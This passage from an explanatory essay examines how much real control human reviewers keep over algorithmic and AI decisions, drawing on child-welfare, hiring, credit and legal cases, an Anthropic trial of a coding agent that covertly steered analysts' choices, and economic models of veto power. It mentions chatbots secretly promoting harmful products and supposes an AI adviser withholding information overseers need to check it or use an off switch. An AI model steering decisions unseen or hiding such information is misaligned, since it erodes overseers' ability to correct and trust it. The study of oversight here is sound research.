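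The tool changed which families were investigated more than how many. Among cases that would have deserved a flag, the share that workers sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. The share of all calls that they sent for investigation stayed at about 45%, probably because the county was already investigating as many cases as it could afford.

Workers did not follow it blindly, though. They sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better still at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations in the first group led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% in the second.

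Workers may have done this without realising that anything was wrong with the tool. A worker who hears a frightening call will probably send it for investigation whether the score is 12 or 19. The result still shows that workers had useful evidence of their own and used it even when the score was low. The British mammogram readers did worse when the AI failed to mark a cancer, perhaps because they and the AI were looking at the same image. Allegheny's workers heard the call, while the tool used only government records, and they could also look up the correct records.

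De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that all these workers had done the job without a score, so people who started later might have relied on it more. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model should have calculated, and even a correctly calculated score can be a bad prediction. Workers rejected mistaken flags more often, but they still followed more than half of them. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway, but the study can't show how often workers would have referred them for one without the flag. A worker who closes a flagged case also risks blame if the child is later harmed, as a judge does when releasing a defendant against a recommendation.

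### Professionals and a biased AI

The fault in Allegheny affected different kinds of families, but an AI can also repeatedly make the same mistake about one group. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers would correct such mistakes in hiring and lending decisions, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The 1,411 participants were human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair.

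Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Human oversight did not prevent the generic AI from causing discrimination. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, the fair AI reduced gender bias, but participants' own biases still affected their choices. In interviews, participants prioritized their company's interests over fairness.

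The 55% rate may be consistent with an earlier summary of the same experiment, EU Policy Lab (2024), which stated that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. When two applicants are equally good, someone who ignored the AI would still pick the one it recommended about half the time, so 55% could reflect very little influence. More importantly, the rate was the same for both AIs, which means that participants did not filter out the biased advice.

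Signing off on a computer's biased finding doesn't prove that an official was careless, because bias is hard to spot when someone reviews one decision at a time, as in the University of Washington's hiring experiment.

### When a score counts as a decision

A law that bans important decisions by computer alone has to specify how much a person must contribute. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then she can usually demand that a human look at the case. If an employee's signature were enough to count as human involvement, organisations could easily avoid the rule.

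The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in December 2023. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the bank her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which could, wouldn't be responsible for the decision.

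Whether a bank draws strongly on a score depends on how much the score influences its decision. But the evidence in the case was closer to an agreement rate, since the referring German court had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. A court could test for influence by checking whether the bank's decision changes when the score changes and the rest of the file doesn't, for example after the agency corrects an error.

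Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review was not much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that the employees had the necessary knowledge, and the employees had not spoken to the drivers. In 2021, a lower court had accepted Uber's account of the review.

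The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has tried to give organisations more specific guidance. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on court decisions, scientific research and the experience of AP staff, and quotes a complaint that there are few precedents to work from.

### Telling people about automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these rules were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026.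 In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses like those above.

Reviewers must be able to reverse an output. Knowing about automation bias seems to protect them only weakly, since errors in a chatbot's advice influenced the Pakistani doctors despite their training. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should also keep measuring how well their human overseers perform, because oversight that nobody tests could leave people worse off. An organisation could do this by occasionally adding a case with a known error and checking whether the reviewer catches it.

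### The British and Californian tests

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour). The Act leaves the government to specify in later regulations what counts as meaningful.

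California's privacy regulator is more specific. Its rules cover businesses that use software to replace human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, and those already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the software's output and use it to make the decision
- analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
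- have the authority to change the decision

These conditions would rule out some empty reviews. A manager who clicks "approve" on a list of names without opening the files doesn't meet the second condition. If the rules had applied to Poland's counsellors, they would have had the authority to change a profile but might have failed the first condition, because the ministry kept the scoring formula secret. Allegheny's workers would probably have met all three.

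However, a reviewer can meet every condition and still let the software determine the result, like the participants in the heart-sound experiment who gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. The "draws strongly" test could detect this because it concerns how the score affects the decision. But the test could also count a score as the decision when a conscientious bank relies on it heavily because it is accurate. A regulator who wants to know both whether a reviewer is capable and whether she affects the result has to check each separately.

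### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. These policies let agencies use algorithms that might be wrong or unfair, on the assumption that a person will catch the mistakes. Green argues that research doesn't support this assumption, because people are generally poor at judging an algorithm's advice and often make its results worse when they intervene.

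His second objection is that ineffective oversight can do harm. The presence of a human makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so agencies adopt systems they might otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official who signed. That official may be a caseworker who has four minutes for each interview, didn't design the formula and may not be allowed to see it.

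Green proposes replacing this with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. Its justification would need democratic review and approval before the agency could introduce the system.

The Allegheny results count against the first objection, because workers there rejected mistaken flags more often than other flags. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, also argues that researchers have concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the conditions in which officials work. In her study of the Polish tool, she identifies policy, organisation, professional standards and technology as influences on how well staff oversee it. If she is right, an agency may be able to improve oversight by giving officials more time, better information and an easier way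 to disagree.

This reply weakens Green's general claim about human ability but not his proposal, since an agency with evidence like Allegheny's could use it to justify its system. Such evidence usually doesn't exist until after the system is in use, though, and Allegheny's came from an accident that nobody would have been allowed to create on purpose. An agency would have to rely on a pilot, or on experiments with invented cases in which officials have less at stake.

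Democratic approval can also become a formality. Poland's parliament passed the law on profiling in March 2014 without knowing how the system would divide people. The ministry had finished the questionnaire and its scoring the previous December, but it did not tell legislators about its target of 20%, 60% and 20% for the three groups. Green's second stage would therefore work only if the agency had to disclose the formula and its likely effects.

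People may also want a human reviewer for reasons other than accuracy. A driver accused of fraud can tell a reviewer that someone else was using his account, and the reviewer can look into it. Even a reviewer who rarely changes a decision may be worth having if she hears such evidence, which the software never received. But this is a reason to let people speak to someone with the power to help them, which neither the Polish nor the Uber review reliably provided.

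### How fair a brief review looks

Some direct evidence now supports Green's second objection. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who considered an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

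Participants thought the algorithm deciding alone was less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer, even one who did very little checking, closed this gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn that this could encourage "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a badly flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

Their participants may have had a sensible reason for caring little about how long the review took. Someone who believes the algorithm is usually right might think a brief check is enough to catch an obvious mistake, and might value having a person answerable for the result. But the experiments suggest that an agency can't use public confidence to tell whether its reviewers are doing their job, and that paying them to spend longer on each case would gain it little public approval. People judging decisions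 about others may also have been easier to satisfy than a defendant who had just been refused bail.

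## Expert analysts working with an AI agent

Judges and caseworkers usually see a computer's finding at one point, shortly before they decide. An *AI agent* takes part in the whole job, carrying out multi-step tasks such as cleaning data and writing and running code, while a person directs and reviews the work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested that assumption in a randomised trial at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and published the results in October 2026.

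### Five decisions, five coin flips

The 50 participants were professional analysts who practise causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what effect something had. All had passed a knowledge test and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, according to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report. Just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI site.

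Each participant acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative with a subsidised advisory service. About 40% of its members had enrolled, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3–4% to be worth continuing, but the board hadn't defined productivity. Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

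They had to make four analytical decisions before the final recommendation. Each of the five had two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | Option | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
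| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

*Difference-in-differences* compares how much enrolled farms changed after joining with how much other farms changed over the same period. A *levels adjustment* compares the two groups directly and corrects for known differences between them.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision by each analyst. The agent had instructions, hidden from the participants, to argue for that option, but also to stay honest, falsify no data and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. It made an honest case for a reasonable choice, unlike the chatbots in an earlier experiment, which secretly promoted harmful products.

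### The agent's side, 86% of the time

On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's influence (twice the agreement rate minus one) was 72 percentage points (p < 0.001).

This effect is much stronger than the one in the Dane County bail trial, where seeing the tool's recommendation changed about a fifth of the decisions in which judges would otherwise have disagreed with it. For the analysts, the same calculation gives at least 72%, since agreement rose by 36 points out of a possible 50. The judges had years of experience with the same question, while the analysts were new to farming and faced decisions that the researchers chose because neither option was wrong.

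KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no opinion at that point. In 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

A coding agent can also turn its suggestion into a default. If it suggests yield per hectare and then writes code to calculate it, the analyst has to interrupt the work to get a different measure. The trial can't separate this effect from persuasion, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

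Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the agent influenced people, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate protective effect from any of these factors.

### How the measure and method settled the recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted that decision by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Someone who looked only at this step might conclude that the analysts had used their own judgement on the decision that mattered most.

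However, the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions, which were randomly assigned before the analyst opened the data, were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The random assignment therefore had a large influence on what the board would hear.

They could do so because each analytical decision could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3–4%. Suppose the advisers persuade farmers to use more fertiliser, which raises yield per hectare by 6% and operating costs per hectare by 4%. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only about 2% (1.06 ÷ 1.04 = 1.019), so the service passes the board's test if benefit is measured by yield per hectare but fails if it is measured by yield per unit of cost. The choice of farms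 can matter as much. If the farmers who enrolled were those with the most to gain, the service may have raised their productivity by 5%, although it would raise the full membership's average by only 2%.

An analyst who accepts yield per unit of cost as the measure in the first ten minutes can still reach the conclusion the agent's earlier preference led to, even if she rejects everything it later says about the recommendation. By then she has an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, so the agent would have to persuade her to contradict her own figure. The trial also tested whether the agent's preference led analysts to do this. Such contradictions were 23 points more common with the preference, but the result was inconclusive (p = 0.110).

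The 17 and the 23 each come from one decision per analyst, compared with four for the main result, so neither shows that the direct effect is zero. The 82% is also rough because four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes, which leaves about three analysts for each. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

The claims handler could lose control of a payment in the same way. If the AI has valued the flooded kitchen at the price of new units, she can check every line of the £4,200 valuation and find no mistake. Valuing the old units at their second-hand price might have given £2,500, but she may never learn that there was a choice between the two methods.

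### Analysts who had already taken a side

When the agent contradicted a view that an analyst had already stated, the analyst switched to the agent's side 60% of the time. Analysts were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed than when it agreed (p < 0.001), which implies that they switched about 7% of the time when it agreed. Analysts changing their minds on their own therefore explains little of the switching.

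Even so, 40% of the contradicted analysts kept their own view, whereas across all four decisions people went against the agent only 14% of the time. Taking a position first may have made analysts slightly less likely to defer to the agent. But nobody assigned them to speak first, so those who did may already have had firm opinions. The agent usually spoke first, so the 40% figure probably comes from a few dozen decisions at most.

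### Explaining the choice afterwards

When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Most accurately remembered which options they had chosen, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. No participant suspected that the agent's preferences had been set in advance, and those who always followed its preferences were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

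The other 85% may not have deceived themselves. An analyst who justifies a method normally gives the reasons for it, and she wouldn't mention the textbook where she learned them either. She may also have understood the agent's argument and agreed with it. But her manager can't tell from the written justification whether she weighed two options or heard about only one. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of how much it influenced them.

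### Faster work with fewer serious errors

The researchers recruited 61 analysts, 11 of whom worked without AI. Six of their 11 analyses (55%) had serious flaws in the method or code, compared with three of the 50 (6%) done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

The 11 apparently chose to work without the agent, so the comparison isn't randomised, and they may have differed from the others in skill or habits. The gap in serious flaws is still large enough to give an employer good reason to want the agent. Fewer serious flaws also make the agent's influence harder to notice. A colleague who reviews the analysis for mistakes will usually find none, because yield per unit of cost is a good measure.

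### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

The trial used one task, with synthetic data and a fictional client. Participants had no career or reputation at stake, and they couldn't draw on years of dealing with the same board. An agricultural economist would probably have arrived with a view on how to measure productivity. All of this could make the 86% higher than it would be in ordinary work.

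The instruction to take sides could do the same. An agent without that instruction might present both options more evenly, but it wouldn't necessarily be neutral. When the researchers ran the agent with no assigned preferences, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. This left room to adjust the plan to early results, but no plausible adjustment would produce a 72-point effect if none existed. Late registration is a bigger concern for borderline results, such as the 17-point effect on the final recommendation.

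Anthropic was also studying its own product. The main finding is bad publicity for a company whose customers rely on reviewing the agent's work, so a commercial motive is unlikely to explain it. The figures on speed and errors are more flattering, but come from the weakest comparison in the study. Nobody has yet repeated the trial with another company's agent.

### Whether this is a failure at all

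The researchers chose decisions with two defensible answers, so following the agent was not over-reliance in the usual sense of accepting a wrong answer. An analyst with no preference between two sound methods loses no accuracy by letting the agent choose, and she saves time. Few people would object if a senior colleague influenced her in the same way.

This defence works better for some of the decisions than for others. The choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost depends on what the cooperative wants. If land is scarce, the board may care most about yield per hectare, while a board whose members are in debt may care more about costs. Weighting by production gives large farms more influence on the result. These are questions for the client, and an analyst who settles them without noticing has decided for the board without its knowledge.

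The board didn't have to accept an arbitrary answer either, because the analyst could have reported that the service passes on one measure and fails on the other. Turner says that before he puts his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how other choices might change the conclusion. By that standard, the analyst fails by hiding the choice from the board, whichever option they take. Analysts working alone can fail in the same way, and the trial doesn't show how often they do, but their choices would at least vary with their training and experience.

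### When everyone uses the same model

That variation could shrink if many analysts used an agent with the same preferences. Suppose 1,000 analysts do the Greenfields analysis, and each has an independent 86% chance of following the agent on each of the four analytical decisions. About 547 would follow it on all four (0.86⁴ ≈ 0.547). If they decided by coin toss, about 63 would make the same four choices. The true number with an agent would probably be higher than 547, since someone who follows it once is likely to follow it again.

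If ten teams reach the same conclusion this way, they might all depend on a single preference that none of them had examined, even though their results would look like ten independent confirmations. Averaging their estimates wouldn't help, because averaging reduces error only when the errors differ. Herdağdelen and colleagues are particularly concerned about research on AI safety, where an AI's preferences could shape the studies meant to check it.

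Evidence is mixed on how much AI agents make research more uniform. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) summarises a paper by Serafin Grundl in which AI systems and human researchers performed the same causal inference tasks. The median AI and human estimates were similar. Estimates from separate AI runs differed substantially, but the human estimates included more extreme values. Uniformity may depend on the task, since the Greenfields analysis offered only two options at each step.

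Some variation among human analysts is also worth losing. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) revisits a project in which many research teams used the same data to estimate whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The teams' prior beliefs were a major reason their answers differed. Teams opposed to immigration tended to choose different measures and countries from teams in favour of it. When two AI agents were given an anti-immigration belief, each agent's average estimate hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

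A shared agent could therefore protect research from the researchers' own politics. A professional body can do something similar by adopting a standard method, but it has to give reasons that its members can dispute. An agent's tendency to choose one measure over another comes from its training, and it may change with the next version of the model without anyone announcing it.

### Twenty professionals thinking aloud

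The farm trial used decisions without a wrong answer, so it can't show whether experts catch an agent's mistakes. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a task in which the agent usually makes a serious mistake. The participants were data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers, and they described their thinking as they worked. The team used a questionnaire to class eight as experts in data science and 12 as novices.

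The analysts had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using GitHub Copilot's agent with a Claude model. The written instructions warned that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that record. Without guidance, the agent tends to build the substitute from the same information it then uses for prediction. For instance, it might count everyone who sends few emails as having left, then "predict" departures from the number of emails. Such a model scores 90% or more on accuracy but provides no information about who will leave.

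Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. None of the 11 participants who produced them noticed it, including four experts. Only two participants, both data scientists, showed that they had spotted or deliberately avoided the problem.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for understanding their own analysis | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain what information their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
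| Trained a model with the flaw and missed it | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Expertise helped people understand the work, but only if they used it. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One of them gave the task to several agents at once, did not look at the intermediate steps and ran out of time before he could review the result. The four participants who both steered the method and questioned the output closely were all experts, and they finished less of the task. Across the whole group, people who understood their analysis well completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the rest.

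Asking the agent to check itself did not solve the problem. One participant had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked whether the result met all the requirements. Both handed in complete analyses that missed the flaw. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their work, although it was no better. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they would be.

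Ma and colleagues present these patterns as hypotheses, because 20 people from one company are too few to confirm them. The time limit was very short for a task that job applicants had several days to complete. No group attempted the task without AI, and some of the difficulty may come from checking any finished analysis. In a separate exercise without an agent, nobody noticed that a report described a correlation of about −0.005, which is practically zero, as a meaningful negative relationship.

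Expertise was associated with better understanding in this study but didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence in the farm trial. These findings seem to conflict, but everyone in the farm trial was a trained analyst, while participants in this study ranged from designers to senior data scientists. Expertise is also more useful for finding a mistake than for resisting a sound argument. For example, a data scientist who sees implausibly high accuracy has a reason to check again, but a suggestion to measure yield per hectare wouldn't alert her to a problem.

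### Approving an agent's steps

Coding agents can ask for permission before they edit a file or run a command, so the user makes many small final decisions. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, users sometimes stop paying attention to these requests when a task needs dozens of actions.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users of Claude Code more often let it work without approving each step. They also interrupt it more, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. When developers connected to Anthropic's models through their own software, 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex ones.

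Like an agreement rate, an interruption rate is a poor measure of control. Most steps in a coding task are routine, such as opening a file, so a user who leaves 91% of steps alone may still be directing the work closely. New users who approve each action have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action before it happens. The figures also count every step equally, although the step that defines productivity can matter more than all the others combined.

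A separate analysis by Anthropic found a clear division of labour in Claude Code, with people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. That division may be safe for a website, but in the farm trial the choice between difference-in-differences and a levels adjustment was about how to do the analysis, and it helped determine whether the board would hear "roll out" or "discontinue". Claude Code also has a mode in which users review and edit the agent's whole plan before it starts. Users can then question the choice of measure while it is still easy to change, but if the plan lists only yield per hectare, they have to think of the alternative themselves.

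## What a final say is worth when someone else prepares the choice

Someone who can throw out an AI agent's whole plan before it starts seems to be in charge of the result. So does a judge who can reject a risk tool's recommendation, or a claims handler who can refuse a payment. The reasoning behind this impression is short:

1. The person can reject any proposal.
2. Whoever can reject any proposal controls the outcome.
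3. Therefore, the person controls the outcome.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 is formally true of most systems, but less often true in practice. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. Laws on automated decisions set similar conditions.

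Even if an organisation meets all of them, premise 2 can be false. A veto lets a person stop something, but what happens instead depends on the alternatives and how much she knows about them. Two economic models, much older than current AI systems, help explain why.

### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local referendums on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and residents can only vote yes or no. If they vote no, the default, or *fallback*, takes effect. This might be last year's budget or no budget at all.

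The model works in much the same way with a single decider. Suppose she wants a department to spend 40, the fallback is 10 and the department wants 90. She minds overspending and underspending equally. The fallback is 30 below her ideal, so she will accept anything up to 30 above her ideal. A department that knows this proposes 70, and she approves, since the model assumes that people approve when they are indifferent. She has used her veto sensibly, but the result is as far from her ideal as the fallback was.

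Now suppose she can replace the offer with her own figure of 40, but doing so takes time and trouble that she counts as a cost of 5. Getting 40 at that cost is as good for her as getting 45 for free, so no offer above 45 passes. If the cost is 20, the department can get up to 60. In general, when the fallback is below her ideal:

highest offer she accepts = her ideal + the smaller of (her ideal − the fallback) and (the cost of an alternative)

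| Fallback | Cost of replacing the offer with 40 | Highest offer she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | She can't replace it | 70 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | 5 | 45 |
| 30 | She can't replace it | 50 |
| 40 | She can't replace it | 40 |

She can reject any offer in every row, yet what the department gets ranges from 40 to 70. Her control therefore depends on the fallback and on how easily she can propose an alternative. Romer and Rosenthal compare the proposer to a monopolist and describe the difficulty of forming alternatives as "barriers to entry".

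One odd consequence of the model is that people can gain by giving up part of their veto. If the department may spend 30 without asking anyone, the fallback rises from 10 to 30 and the most it can get approved falls from 70 to 50. The model also has an odd consequence when a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. Voters approve a more expensive new bridge when the old one is worse, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a replacement so expensive that all of them would have preferred a cheaper one.

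Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test using Oregon school districts, which could levy an amount based on their 1916 spending plus 6% a year without a vote. If the model is right, districts with a low 1916 figure should have ended up with larger school budgets than otherwise similar districts, because their voters faced a worse fallback. Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing the test when they published the paper.

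A claims handler can face the same problem. Suppose she thinks £4,000 is fair, but rejecting the software's figure leaves the customer with nothing. An insurer that wants to save money could set the software to propose £500, and she would approve it because £500 is better than nothing. If she can enter her own figure, and minds the extra paperwork as much as an error of £300, she will replace any proposal below £3,700.

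The model assumes the proposer knows exactly what the decider will accept. A proposer who has to guess may ask for too much and be refused, or ask for less to be safe.

A person who faces several choices in a row can also protect herself by looking ahead. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the American Political Science Review, describes earlier theory in which an agenda setter has almost dictatorial power over people who vote for whatever they like best at each step, but much less over people who consider where each step leads. The article finds that agenda setters have more power than this theory implied, even over people who look ahead, once the agenda can take all the forms that legislatures commonly use. In the farm trial, looking ahead would have meant questioning the measure of productivity before it largely settled the recommendation.

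### Why better advice leads to less checking

In the budget example, the decider knows what every option is worth to her. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, consider what happens when she doesn't. They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A manager can always overrule a subordinate, but she has good reason not to if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. If she hasn't studied the matter, she approves his proposal because her own pick might be worse.

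Their model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who advises her. They can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates them, and some are bad enough that nobody would choose one at random. The model uses these terms:

- *B* is what the principal gains from the project that is best for her.
- *e* is the chance that the adviser finds out what the projects are worth.
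- *α* (alpha) is the share of B that she can expect from the project the adviser likes best. If α is 1, she loses nothing by following him.
- *E* is the chance that she finds out for herself, and represents how much effort she puts into checking.
- *g(E)* is the cost of that effort, and *g′(E)* is the cost of slightly more of it.

If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite and gets B. If only the adviser is informed, she approves his favourite and can expect αB. If neither is informed, they do nothing and she gets nothing. Her expected gain is therefore EB + (1 − E)αeB − g(E), and she does best by checking until the cost of a little more equals the benefit:

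g′(E) = (1 − αe)B

She can expect αeB from the adviser's proposals without checking them. The right-hand side is what she can still gain by finding out for herself, and it shrinks as the adviser improves.

Suppose B = 1, α = 0.9 and g(E) = E²/2. Then g′(E) = E, so her best level of checking is 1 − 0.9e. The table compares an adviser who is informed half the time with one who is informed 95% of the time.

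| | e = 0.5 | e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the principal is informed (E) | 55% | 14.5% |
| Chance that she approves the adviser's project unchecked | 22.5% | 81% |
| Her expected gain, after the cost of checking | 0.60 | 0.87 |

With the better adviser, the decision-maker keeps the right to overrule him but loses most of her real authority. She still ends up better off. She can reasonably check less, because most of the extra checks would only have confirmed that his proposal was good enough.

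Her attention also affects the adviser, who in the model puts in less effort when she is likely to overrule him. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), in an early application to AI, points out that a principal might therefore gain by staying uninformed. This may matter little for software that works equally hard whether or not anyone overrules it, but people may also put in less effort when they work with AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2020 result by Athey and colleagues in which workers try less hard to find things out when an AI often decides for them. If the workers' information is valuable enough, an organisation may do better to leave the decision with them, or even to spend less on making the AI reliable, even though the AI predicts better than they do.

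### When the adviser is less loyal than he seems

The principal chooses how much to check based on her belief about α. Suppose she believes it is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. With the better-informed adviser, she is informed 14.5% of the time, when 52.5% would be best. She expects a gain of 0.87 and gets 0.54. Most of the shortfall arises because the adviser is less useful than she thought, but the right amount of checking would still have raised her gain to 0.61.

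She therefore loses 0.07 by checking too little. She would lose 0.02 from the same mistake about α with the adviser who is informed only half the time. In this example, the loss from misjudging an adviser's aims grows with the square of e, because a better-informed adviser makes more proposals that she approves unchecked.

She also has fewer chances to discover the mistake. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that she and the adviser prefer the same project. She can compare his favourite with hers only when both of them are informed, which will happen in about 14 of 100 decisions with the better-informed adviser. If α is 0.9, she should disagree once or twice. If it is 0.5, she will disagree about seven times and should become suspicious. But if it is 0.8, she will disagree about three times, which she could easily put down to chance.

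The adviser may not want to help the decision-maker check the options herself. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser with information that would make her investigation easier gains from sharing it only if the share of his best result that he can expect from her favourite project is larger than the probability that he is informed. If that share is 0.9, an adviser who is informed half the time would want to share the information, while one who is informed 95% of the time would rather withhold it. An AI would behave like this only if its training had given it aims that her checking could frustrate. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* raises the same concern about whether a robot would share the information that a person needs to use its off switch.

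The model assumes that an adviser who has learned nothing admits it, so the principal never approves a guess. Chatbots often answer even when they don't know, as in the experiment on film questions. For an AI, α therefore has to cover confident mistakes as well as different aims, which makes it harder to estimate.

When an AI draws up the options and is also the main source of information about them, the problems in both models occur together. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system which proposes the menu and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off on every decision.

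Premise 2 therefore needs some conditions. The power to reject any proposal gives a person control if they can accept the fallback or easily substitute an alternative, and if they know enough to recognise a bad proposal.

### Deference, unused vetoes and good advice

A defender of the final say might answer that deferring to a good adviser is a way of exercising control. The principal in the example chose to check less, and her expected gain rose from 0.60 to 0.87. This reply works if she knows α fairly accurately. *Behavioural feasible set* cites a 2002 result by Dessein that delegation is efficient only when the adviser's preferences are close enough to the delegator's.

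The person with the final say also has to have chosen to defer, and be able to change her mind. A Polish counsellor who had four minutes for an interview didn't choose to rely on the computer's profile in this sense, because others had set the time limit. The same applies to a handler who has approved so many claims unread that she can no longer value one herself.

A veto can also restrain a proposer even if nobody uses it. In the budget example, the department wants 90 but proposes 70 because it knows the decider would reject anything higher. She never rejects a proposal, so her agreement rate is 100%, but without her veto the department would have spent 20 more.

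This works only if the proposer expects to lose something by going too far. A department that has lost one referendum will probably ask for less next time, but an AI model won't change its proposals if nobody uses the record of overrides to improve it. If its developer trains it to get more approvals, its proposals may get better. They may also settle at the limit of what reviewers will accept, like the offer of 70, or just become more persuasive.

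A veto can also help someone who knows very little. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one of the projects would harm the principal, so she can refuse to approve anything until the adviser proves that he isn't proposing that one. A claims handler could refuse to release a large payment until the file contains a surveyor's report. Using a veto this way requires evidence that the person can verify and a fallback that they would accept while they wait.

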